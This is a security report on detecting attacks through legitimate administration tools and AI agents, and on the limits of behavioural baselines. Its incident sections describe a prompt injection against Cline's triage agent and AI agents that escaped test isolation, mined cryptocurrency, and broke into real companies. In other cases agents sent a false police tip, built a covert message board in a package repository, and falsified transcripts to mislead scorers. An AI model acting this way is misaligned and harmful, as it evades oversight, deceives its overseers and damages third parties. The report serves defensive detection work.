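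A command's effects and the servers it contacts should count for more than how it is written. An expense-report agent has no reason to copy a company's account database, however ordinary each command looks and whether a person or a model wrote it. The sequence of events is also still largely useful for detection. A download followed by a working scanner is different from one followed by a program reading saved passwords and contacting an unknown server.

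In their 2024 guidance, the agencies say that the use of automated tools should be predictable in its hours, the computers involved and the accounts it can affect. This advice adapts well to computer-use agents. An agent's commands will never be that predictable, but a company can still decide that its expense-report agent should work on one laptop, under one account, and with a handful of websites.

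Attackers already use legitimate AI tools to live off the land. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that attackers had injected malicious prompts into such tools at more than 90 organisations, to generate commands that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. Zeki Turedi, a CrowdStrike technology executive, told ITPro that an agent can reach much further across a business than PowerShell. He recommended combining records from user accounts, endpoints and applications. CrowdStrike sells products for this, but the advice would help in the earlier example of receipts uploaded to a stranger's account.

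Causal graphs work best when each program has a few clear inputs and outputs, but an agent may read 30 receipts, two emails and a web page before it acts. The graph then connects all of them to the agent's next upload. If the upload goes to an unknown website, an analyst can use the graph to list everything the agent had read by then, but not to identify which item, if any, contained the instruction to upload.

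## What do attacks through genuine administration tools teach?

The technician who fixed the accountant's scanner reached his laptop through the company's remote-support tool. A criminal could use the same product to reach the laptop by tricking the accountant into installing a second copy that the criminal controls, taking over the system the help desk already uses, or signing in with the technician's stolen password. All three methods use genuine software but leave different evidence.

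| Evidence | Attacker installs a new copy | Attacker takes over the existing installation | Attacker misuses an administrator's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Genuine | Genuine | Genuine |
| Copy on the laptop | New, and missing from the company's records | The approved one | The approved one |
| Controlling server | The attacker's own, or an account rented from the vendor | The usual one | The usual one |
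| Account behind the command | The attacker's | Perhaps none, if the attacker entered through a software flaw | A real administrator's |
| Best place to look | The laptop, and the email that delivered the installer | The server's logs, and what arrives on the managed computers | Records of sign-ins and administrators' actions |

### New copies of genuine products

Criminals have long installed remote monitoring and management (RMM) tools after breaking into a network. *Goodbye loaders, hello RMM* (Villadsen and Larson, 2025), a Proofpoint paper for the Virus Bulletin conference, reports that from mid-2024 criminals increasingly emailed genuine RMM tools to victims as the first program to install. A group that Proofpoint calls TA583 had mostly sent a trojan named AsyncRAT, but switched to the RMM tool ScreenConnect, which it has sometimes used to install AsyncRAT afterwards. TA583 runs several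 campaigns a day, and the largest involve tens of thousands of emails.

By June 2025, Villadsen and Larson were regularly seeing more than a dozen remote monitoring and management (RMM) products in malicious email, with ScreenConnect by far the most common. The group UAC-0050 first sent out NetSupport on 14 January 2025 and sent it at least 11 more times in the following months. Sellers on criminal forums rented out ready-made RMM setups for $250 to $6,000 a month. LOLRMM, a public catalogue, lists nearly 300 remote-access products that attackers could abuse.

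The size of the increase is uncertain because Proofpoint added detections for RMM tools in 2024 and may simply have noticed more of them. Proofpoint's *Remote Monitoring and Management (RMM) Tooling Increasingly an Attacker’s First Choice* reports that the number of emails was still below that of older malware campaigns. But better detection doesn't easily explain TA583's switch from a trojan to a commercial product.

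Proofpoint cannot treat every RMM installer as malware, because many companies use them. Its system first identifies the product, then extracts the copy's settings, and judges the copy by the server that controls it and how it was delivered. For example, each copy of NetSupport contains the name of a licence holder. UAC-0050 used copies with the same licence name as those in a separate series of fake browser updates. That licence name is therefore a good sign that a copy is malicious, but it does not show which criminals are behind it.

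In February 2026 Microsoft found several phishing campaigns that used TrustConnect's fake workplace apps, such as the Teams installer, to install genuine RMM tools. Each fake app set itself to start with Windows and ran encoded PowerShell commands to download ScreenConnect. The attacker also installed Tactical RMM and MeshAgent so that removing one tool would not end access.

The victims trusted familiar names and a valid signature. A defender might also have trusted ScreenConnect, which many help desks use. The sequence was abnormal, because a meeting app has no reason to download a remote-control tool, let alone three. The ScreenConnect programs also had revoked certificates. Microsoft treats the unsigned installer as a further warning, but notes that installers for the self-hosted version are unsigned by default, so an honest company that runs its own server would also have an unsigned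 installer.

Microsoft's analysts reconstructed the campaigns from endpoint telemetry after the tools were running on victims' computers. This was too late to prevent remote control, but perhaps early enough to prevent theft or ransomware, neither of which Microsoft reports.

### Suppliers' access to their customers

Many small firms hire a managed service provider, a company that manages many clients' computers. An attacker who takes over the provider's remote monitoring and management (RMM) server can send commands to all of those computers.

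On 2 July 2021, the ransomware group REvil exploited flaws in VSA, a remote monitoring and management (RMM) product made by Kaseya. It attacked VSA servers that managed service providers ran themselves, and used them to send the providers' clients a fake software update that encrypted their files for ransom. Kaseya said the attack affected fewer than 60 of its direct customers and fewer than 1,500 businesses that depended on them.

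The clients' computers ran the update because it came from the server that normally managed them. Kaseya had also advised customers to exempt its working folders from antivirus scans, an exception as risky as those some companies now make for coding agents. The update behaved abnormally by trying to turn off Windows's own antivirus protection before it encrypted anything. Kaseya learned of the attack that afternoon from internal and outside reports and told customers to shut down their servers, but some businesses had already lost their files.

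In May 2025, Sophos described a similar attack that was detected sooner at one victim. An intruder took over a provider's copy of SimpleHelp, another RMM product, and used it to spread DragonForce ransomware. Sophos noticed a suspicious SimpleHelp installer that the provider's genuine system had sent out. It blocked the ransomware and shut the intruder out at a client that used its monitoring service. The provider and its clients without that service suffered encryption and data theft. Sophos has a commercial interest in this account, but the case shows that endpoint software can stop an attack that arrives through a trusted channel if the software still examines what the channel delivers.

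A supplier can also have access to customers' cloud accounts without having any program on the customers' laptops. Jones (2026), in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*, reported on 19 October that ConnectWise, the company behind ScreenConnect, had suspended its Cloud Backup service. Managed service providers said that an attacker had used compromised credentials to enter tenants, customers' separate areas within Microsoft's cloud.

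Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, and describes the abuse of application credentials. A program uses such credentials to sign in without a person, so the extra login checks that protect employees' accounts, such as a confirmation request on a phone, don't help. Here, customers had trusted an application and connected it to their own data.

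Storm-0940 automated its attacks with ARTEX, an AI framework for security testing. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that Microsoft counted more than 2,250 targeted tenants and 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Most of the targeting failed. But Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that in several cases the group gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organisation.

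If the attempts were spread evenly over the tenants, each would have received little more than one a minute. An individual company could easily overlook that, but Microsoft runs the sign-in service for all of them and could see the whole burst.

### The wipe at Stryker

On 11 March 2026, employees of Stryker, an American medical equipment maker, found that their devices had been erased. Krebs on Security (2026) relayed accounts from the company's Irish offices that devices were blank and login pages showed the logo of Handala, a hacker group with links to Iranian intelligence. Some employees lost the data on their personal phones because they used those phones for work email.

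Five days later, Stryker (2026) confirmed in a letter that the attacker had used Microsoft Intune to wipe laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers. IT departments use Intune to manage computers and phones. It can erase devices because a company may need to delete its data from a lost or stolen phone.

Stryker at first reported no malware, and the attack became known as one carried out without it. The company corrected this on 23 March. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) disclosed that the attacker had used a malicious file to run commands and hide activity, but that the file could not spread. The Justice Department called the incident a "destructive malware attack" when it seized a website on which Iran's intelligence ministry had claimed responsibility. Stryker's two statements give a more precise account, in which malware helped the attacker hide and the attacker used Intune to wipe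 devices.

An anonymous source described how the attacker got control of Intune. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* repeats a report by the news site BleepingComputer that the attacker took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a Global Administrator account, which controls the company's entire Microsoft environment. The attacker then used the new account to wipe almost 80,000 devices. Handala had claimed more than 200,000. SOCRadar, a security company, cites the same source as saying the wipe happened between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC, and cautions that Stryker had not confirmed the full sequence of events.

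If these figures are right, the account erased more than 400 devices a minute between 1 and 4 a.m. local time at Stryker's Michigan headquarters, and erased more devices in total than the company has employees (56,000). This is abnormal, but only someone who can see all the commands together would notice. Each laptop received a genuine command from a genuine Microsoft service, as it would have if its owner had reported it stolen.

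The first public signs of the attack were the wiped devices, so it seems to have been detected after most of the damage was done. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *Stryker Corporation Partner and Customer Connections to the Stryker Environment* (2026) reports no sign of unauthorised activity after 11 March. Stryker apparently shut the attacker out within a day, but the wipe took only three hours. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe disruption to ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and postponed surgeries for some patients who needed personalised implants.

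Administrators can also do this sort of damage themselves. Topping (2026), in *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*, reports that an engineer received 32 months in prison for a 2023 attack that included locking the company's administrators out of its network and demanding $750,000. Better login checks, which can stop a thief with a stolen password, do little against an employee who is entitled to sign in.

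### Controls for administration tools

A company can approve a specific installation instead of a product name. Each copy of ScreenConnect has its own 16-digit identifier, and its settings include the address of the server that controls it. If the IT department lists its own identifiers and addresses, it can spot a copy that uses a different server, even if the publisher is the same. Approving everything on the vendor's cloud would be too broad, because attackers can register accounts there too. Proofpoint's list of servers that controlled malicious copies in January 2025 includes one on ScreenConnect's own domain.

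Microsoft recommends blocking unapproved tools, if necessary by publisher. Blocking by publisher works well for a company that never uses ScreenConnect, but a company that does use it would have to allow the publisher and check each installation. Such a check would probably have exposed the ScreenConnect copies in the February campaigns. It would not have stopped the attacks on Kaseya's customers or Stryker, where the approved installation delivered the harmful command.

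For those cases, a company needs a record of which account issued each command. Suppose a provider's RMM tool sends an update to every client when no technician is signed in and nobody has scheduled it. If the record shows no account for that command, that is strong evidence that someone bypassed the login. At Stryker, the record would presumably have named an administrator's account. Investigators could have used it to identify which account to disable, but not to recover the data. Preventing the loss would have required someone to act on the warning signs before the harmful command ran, and the best chance was probably when the new Global Administrator was created.

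A week after the Stryker attack, CISA (2026) urged organisations to give each administrator only the permissions the job requires and to use login methods that resist phishing. It also recommended Intune's Multi Admin Approval, which holds sensitive actions until a second administrator's account approves them. These actions include wiping devices, running scripts and changing administrators' permissions.

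Requiring a second approval would have been a serious obstacle to the wipe, although an attacker who can create administrators may also be able to create the second approver. The rule therefore has to cover changes to permissions too, and the second account should belong to another person. The control also depends on the management system not being compromised. REvil's attackers had broken into the servers, so they might have bypassed an approval step there as they bypassed the login.

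When an attack takes only a few hours, holding a command for approval is more useful than sending an alert. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) quotes Microsoft's warning that attackers' agents can work around the clock, including on weekends and holidays. If an alert arrives at two in the morning, the attack may continue until someone wakes up, but a command that needs approval won't run until someone approves it. Requiring approval also delays legitimate work. A company could reduce the delay by letting one administrator wipe a single lost phone and requiring a second administrator's approval for anything larger. It would also need to count repeated small requests, so that an attacker couldn't wipe many phones one at a time.

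### Which controls work for agents?

An administration tool carries out commands that a person or script has chosen, while an agent interprets a request and chooses the commands itself. This difference makes some of the controls less useful than others.

Approving individual installations of a tool works almost the same way for agents. A company can approve an agent only if it is signed in to the company's own vendor account and accepts tasks only from known devices. This check would reject a genuine agent that a criminal had installed and directed from a private account, even though its publisher would pass. It would also reject an agent running on an employee's personal subscription, although that use is more innocent. Like any identity check, it cannot reveal that an agent has been hijacked.

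A record of who issued each command is harder to interpret when an agent acts through an employee's account. Suppose a member of the IT staff asks an agent to retire former employees' laptops. The agent finds an out-of-date staff list and wipes 300 laptops that are still in use. The log shows a valid command under the IT employee's account, but that employee never chose those laptops. With an ordinary administration tool, the employee would have had to select them or write the script that did. A separate account for the agent would at least show that the agent had issued the command.

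To find out what went wrong, an analyst needs the employee's original request, the material the agent read and the commands it chose. If the request named the 300 laptops, the employee made the mistake. If the agent relied on the wrong list, the mistake was its own, unless someone had planted the list to mislead it.

Requiring a second administrator's approval suits agents best, because the approver can judge an action's effect without knowing whose idea it was. An administrator who saw 300 laptops in daily use on the list of affected devices would refuse, whether the agent had misunderstood the request or followed an outsider's instructions. The approver should see the list itself, since an agent that misunderstood the task may also summarise it wrongly.

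Intune, or whichever system carries out the action, should also enforce the approval, not only the agent's own app. The user may have turned off confirmations in the app, and an agent that is blocked may try another route, as Codex did when its download failed. If the agent has only a limited Intune account, any mass wipe it attempts through Intune will need the same approval, whichever route it takes.

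However, rules about bulk actions miss small ones. A hijacked expense-report agent could replace an employee's bank account number by changing one line in one spreadsheet. The finance department would need a different rule to catch this, such as calling the employee to confirm any new account number before paying.

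## How have hijacked and misbehaving agents been noticed?

A phone call about a new bank account number works because it checks the agent's result with someone outside the computer. In the known cases of agents that went wrong, people also mostly found out from sources outside the computer where the agent was working. The clues came from a firewall, public build logs or a victim's security team, and in several cases only from transcripts that someone searched months later.

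### Borrowed authority

Prompt injection is possible because an agent's model reads the user's request and outside material together. Markers separate the two, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a document's, but nothing strictly enforces the difference. An attacker therefore only needs to leave text where the agent will read it, such as in a receipt, an email or a bug report, and doesn't need access to the computer.

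This is a new form of an old problem, the confused deputy, in which someone induces a program with legitimate authority to use that authority on their behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. He described a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) with permission to write to a folder that also held the computer's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

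A programmer could fix Hardy's compiler by making it check whether the user was allowed to write to the named file. An agent is harder to fix because the harmful instruction can be anywhere in the text it reads, with no reliable sign of who wrote it. In both cases, the computer's logs show a permitted program writing to a file it was allowed to change, without recording which outsider caused the change.

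To tell a misbehaving agent from a hijacked one, an analyst has to find out whether the idea for the action first appeared in something the agent read or in the model's own output.

### A bug report at Cline

One suspected hijacking outside a laboratory involved Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up a separate Claude-based agent to sort the bug reports and requests filed on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by filing a report. The report's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

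*Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, 2026) showed that a suitably worded title could make the sorting agent install an outsider's program. That program could plant files in a cache of reusable files that Cline's nightly release process also used, and from there steal the credentials for publishing Cline. The sorting agent had no publishing credentials of its own, so someone who reviewed only its permissions would have missed the danger.

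Khan tested the injection in a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction every time, though he does not give the number of attempts. The agent also had far more tools than it needed to sort bug reports. The result shows how exposed this one agent was, but it is weak evidence of how often injections succeed against computer-use agents in general.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January, sent several reminders and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day, but someone else had apparently already got in. Khan had been checking Cline's public build logs for signs of an attack. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly runs failed without an error message at a clean-up step that rarely fails. Khan's public demonstration tool leaves the same trace.

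Cline then replaced its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line version. On 17 February somebody used the token that still worked to publish an unauthorised release. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later.

The token was certainly misused, but whether the sorting agent was hijacked is uncertain. Khan calls that agent the most obvious way in but says the actual route is unclear, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes the injection only as reported. To confirm the injection, investigators would need the bug report that carried the instruction and the transcript of the agent's run.

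### Agents that malware installs or starts

According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package*, the only change in the unauthorised Cline release was an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate agent from an unrelated project. Developers who installed the release therefore did not get a hijacked agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, considered the overall impact low because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service.

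*Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that Microsoft, which monitors many computers, observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations on the day of the attack. On any single laptop, the new copy would have looked like the developer's own choice.

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, on npm. The install script looked for AI coding agents already on the developer's computer, started them with permission-bypass flags and asked them to find files likely to contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware then uploaded what it collected to public pages under the victims' GitHub accounts.

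In the Nx attack, malware already running with the user's permissions gave the agents their task, rather than diverting them from one the user had set. This difference should be visible in the process tree. With Nx, the package installer started a script that started the agent. When a document hijacks an agent, the user has started the agent normally, and the suspicious processes appear only below it. An analyst who finds an agent collecting passwords should therefore check what started the agent as well as what the agent started. If malware started it, removing only the agent would leave the malware in place.

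### Alibaba's firewall alerts

Researchers at Alibaba initially mistook their own agent's activity for a break-in. They were training ROME, a coding agent, by reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens the behavior that scores well. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

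The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder, which was sensible because intruders often use hacked servers for mining. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the alert times with system telemetry and the agent's training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the actions responsible.

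In one episode, the agent opened an outgoing tunnel to an external address, which could have let someone outside bypass the firewall. Alibaba's researchers had the task prompts, and none of them asked for a tunnel or for mining. Elastic's analysts, by contrast, could not determine whether a developer had wanted the tunnels on the Mac described earlier.

The matching times and the logged tool calls are good evidence that the agent was responsible. It is less clear why the agent behaved this way. The researchers call the behaviour a side effect of training, but they quote no logs and don't explain how mining would have helped with any task. They also don't say how many episodes there were or how long these went on before the first alert.

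### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

Anthropic found its own cases by searching transcripts, without any alert. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed the break-in.

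In these tests, Claude has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. A third, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

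In the PyPI case, the registry's security systems detected the malicious package and removed it after about an hour. By then 15 computers had run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Anthropic learned what Claude had done only from the July search.

Even that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found the set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

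Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models were reckless.

Two experiments with Mythos 5 support the new explanation. In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of the model single results from the incident without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In the second, the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, then let the model continue. It still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

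An analyst who reads a transcript therefore shouldn't take the agent's stated reasons at face value. Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested several on the three July incidents, and one that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the talk of a simulation misled it. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. But Anthropic already knew what to look for, so the tests are a weaker guide to how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar case.

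Simply checking for internet traffic from a supposedly isolated machine would probably have been enough in these four incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have verified the connections beforehand or monitored the logs in real time. But this check works only if the agent is supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

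### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 another Claude model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used only a web form to send police a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about the murder and had a form for sending tips. The model claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

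Anthropic disclosed in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A person would have known not to invent a witness to a murder without a rule against it, but a monitor that only checked for logins, new accounts and purchases would have let the tip through.

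Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that the police website's spam filter caught an AI model's false tip before it reached detectives. This prevented harm to the investigation, but nobody realized at the time that the tip came from an AI model. Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the submission. The police called this an unacceptable two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

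Endpoint telemetry would have been almost useless here because it would have shown a browser connecting to a public website, as the task required. The problem was in the text of the form, which looked plausible unless the reader knew that the writer was a language model and had never been to Philadelphia.

Anthropic's October report also covers cases where Claude exploited software flaws on outside servers or got around restrictions to reach data offered only for a fee. The company turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

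### Messages in a package repository

OpenAI's agents misused a service that they needed for their work. The company trained and tested them in isolated environments, many without internet access, but they could still install software through Artifactory, an internal repository that fetched packages for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in the repository on 12 May 2026 asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other environments found such notes and added their own, using the repository as a message board.

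The agents could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing packages that also let them write files. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the repository, which cleared the notes, but the agents soon began writing messages as folder names. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that this required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

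A sensor in the agents' environments would have recorded connections to the package repository, just as it would for any software install. The repository was the better place to look because it contained the strange folder names.

The agents also exploited real flaws, first to reach the internet and later to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 of them took part in that attack. They were working on a hacking test called ExploitGym, which included tasks that none of OpenAI's models had solved. OpenAI concluded that they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Neither account describes a person telling the agents to attack Hugging Face.

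OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that its agents were using the repository as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
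- On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the repository down. Responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had gained administrator-level control. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July, the monitoring tool reported unusual requests involving accounts connected with the repository. This time OpenAI began to stop the tests.

The sensors detected the scan in June, and the responders correctly identified its source. OpenAI does not explain why the staff let the test continue, but network scans are normal in a hacking test, so the staff may have thought this one harmless once they knew where it came from. Information also got lost inside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

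Hugging Face had an easier case to judge, because nobody had authorised these agents to run code on its servers. The main intrusion began on Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, states that the company detected it earlier that week. A language model helped sort the company's security alerts, and several signals together revealed the attack. Hugging Face could tell from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but did not know which model it used or who was running it. The company reported the attack to law enforcement.

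Elastic has since matched the stages of the attack to its existing detection rules. This vendor comparison, made after the fact, doesn't show how quickly an analyst would have picked those alerts out from the rest. But it fits what happened at Hugging Face, where ordinary security telemetry was enough to reveal an intrusion.

Finding the source required records from both companies. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the name of OpenAI's repository server and the same outside storage account.

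The case also gives reason to doubt agents' transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small, in which the agent had run a different command from the one shown. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different records. A company should keep a command log that the agent cannot change. EDR telemetry can serve as this log if the agent lacks the privileges to interfere with the sensor. An analyst can then compare the process tree with the transcript.

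### First signals and delays

The table compares all the cases except Nx, where malware started the agents. It counts Cline as a suspected hijacking. The last column is a judgement about telemetry from the computers where the agents ran or, in Hugging Face's case, from the computers the agents attacked.

| Case | Permitted tool | First signal | Who noticed | Delay | Would endpoint evidence alone have been enough? |
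|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's sorting agent | Shell | Odd failures in public build logs | An outside researcher | Up to 9 days from the first odd failure to publication | No, the text of the bug report is also needed |
| Alibaba's ROME | Shell and code execution | Firewall alerts | The training team | Not stated | Enough to find the mining and the tunnel, but not to show that no prompt had asked for them |
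| Claude in four hacking tests | Shell and network tools | PyPI's removal of a package in one case, and otherwise the transcripts | Anthropic | About three months or more for the April case, at least six for the January one | Probably, because the machines should have been offline |
| Claude's false police tip | Web browser | A spam filter on the police website | Anthropic | 81 days until the police were told | No |
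| OpenAI's message board | Package repository | A sighting by an internal team | OpenAI staff | About two weeks to the sighting, 68 days to the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests | No, the repository's records are also needed |
| The Hugging Face intrusion | Package repository, along with software flaws | Several related security alerts | Hugging Face | Two to five days, and nine until OpenAI made the connection | Enough to find the intrusion, but not its source |

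Endpoint evidence was most useful when the activity was wrong no matter who had ordered it, such as an agent mining cryptocurrency on a training server or running its own code on Hugging Face's machines. It was least useful when the agent used a permitted tool in a permitted place, as with the police form and the package repository. An employee's laptop is more like those last two cases, because the agent there usually has permission to use the browser, the files and the internet.

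### Cases that nobody noticed

The table contains only cases that somebody noticed and made public, so it can't show how common such incidents are, or what share of them a firewall or a transcript search would catch. Conspicuous behaviour is probably overrepresented, because people are more likely to notice a mining program that uses a lot of computing power or a crashed repository that interrupts their work than a hijacked agent that changes one account number in a spreadsheet.

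The table probably also understates how long incidents go unnoticed, because it includes only those that someone has discovered. An incident that began in January and is still undiscovered has already lasted longer than any case listed. Anthropic's January incident was nearly missed. It came to light because the company was preparing files for outside investigators, after a search it had started only because of another company's disclosure.

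Most of the cases also come from AI developers' own training and tests, often with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are a poor guide to how often an office agent will misbehave. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its hacking tests unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything.

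But developers can find such cases much more easily, because they keep enormous numbers of transcripts and have staff and models to search them. A small company may have only its EDR records and whatever the agent's app has saved on a laptop.

Few hijackings have been confirmed, perhaps because successful injections are rare outside laboratories, or perhaps because companies seldom keep the evidence that would prove one. An attacker can remove the injected instruction from a web page after the agent has read it. Unless the transcript preserved the page's text, an analyst investigating a strange upload could not tell a hijacking from the agent's own mistake.

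## Where does behavioural baselining break down?

An analyst who doesn't have the injected text can still check whether the agent departed from its normal behaviour, but this requires a baseline of that behaviour. CISA and its partners recommend baselines for catching intruders who use built-in tools, and several research groups have tried them on AI agents.

### How to build a baseline

Suppose a company wants a baseline for the agent that prepares expense reports. It first chooses whether to model the agent, the employee, the laptop or a single task. It then collects records for a training period, perhaps six weeks, and assumes nothing bad happened during it. It selects features from these records, such as the programs the agent started, the websites it contacted and the amount of data it sent. A statistical model then uses these features to score how unusual a new session is.

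The company also sets a threshold, and any session that scores above it raises an alarm. A common choice is the score that only 1% of the training sessions exceeded. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The company also decides when to update the model with newer records, because people's work and their agents change.

### Recognising impostors from Unix commands

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, tested whether the commands on a person's account can reveal that someone else is using it. They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. For privacy reasons, they kept the command names but not the arguments.

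The researchers chose 50 users as targets and the other 20 as impostors. Each target's first 5,000 commands served as training data. The test data for each target was 100 blocks of 100 commands, with blocks of an impostor's commands inserted at random points. The people who ran the detectors did not know where the impostors were or how many there were.

Uniqueness, the simplest of the six methods, gave a block a higher score if it contained commands the user had not typed before, especially if few other users typed them. Almost half of the distinct commands in the training data were each used by only one user.

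| Method | What it examines | False alarms | Impostor blocks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | New and rare commands | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Which command follows which | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Longer sequences, or frequencies if many commands are unusual | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Compression | How well new commands compress together with old ones | 5.0% | 65.8% |
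| Sequence-Match | Similarity to past runs of ten commands | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| IPAM | Whether the next command was predictable | 2.7% | 58.9% |

None of the first four methods achieved its target false-alarm rate of 1%. A threshold that only 1% of past activity exceeds does not guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate after people's work changes.

The experiment was deliberately hard because the impostors were ordinary users doing ordinary work. A real thief might type more unusual commands. But each impostor brought a different person's habits to the account, whereas a hijacked agent is still the same program running the same model. In that respect, it could be harder to spot.

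Impostors produced about 237 of the 5,000 test blocks, or 4.7%. At the rates in the table, the uniqueness method would have raised about 93 true alarms and 67 false ones. The one-step Markov method, which missed the fewest impostors, would have raised about 164 true alarms and 319 false ones. Two-thirds of its alarms would have been false, even though impostor blocks were much more common in this data than real attacks usually are.

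### Alerts about AI tools

Intezer's study, published in August 2026, gives an idea of how lopsided the numbers can be. It covers about 16.9 million security alerts from many companies, of which about 73,000, or 0.43%, were related to AI. Intezer divided these into three groups:

- **Noise, 94.1%.** Legitimate activity had triggered a detection rule, often one written before AI agents existed.
- **Security risks, 5.8%.** Nobody had broken in, but there was a genuine exposure, such as an agent running with a permission-bypass flag.
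- **Real attacks, 0.02%.** This is about 15 alerts.

The real attacks Intezer describes were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, including an invoice fraud based on a supposed contract with Anthropic. None of the real attacks came from an organisation's own agent.

Intezer reports that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June. It uses this figure once for the number of these alerts and once for their share of all alerts, and both can be right only if the total number of alerts hardly changed.

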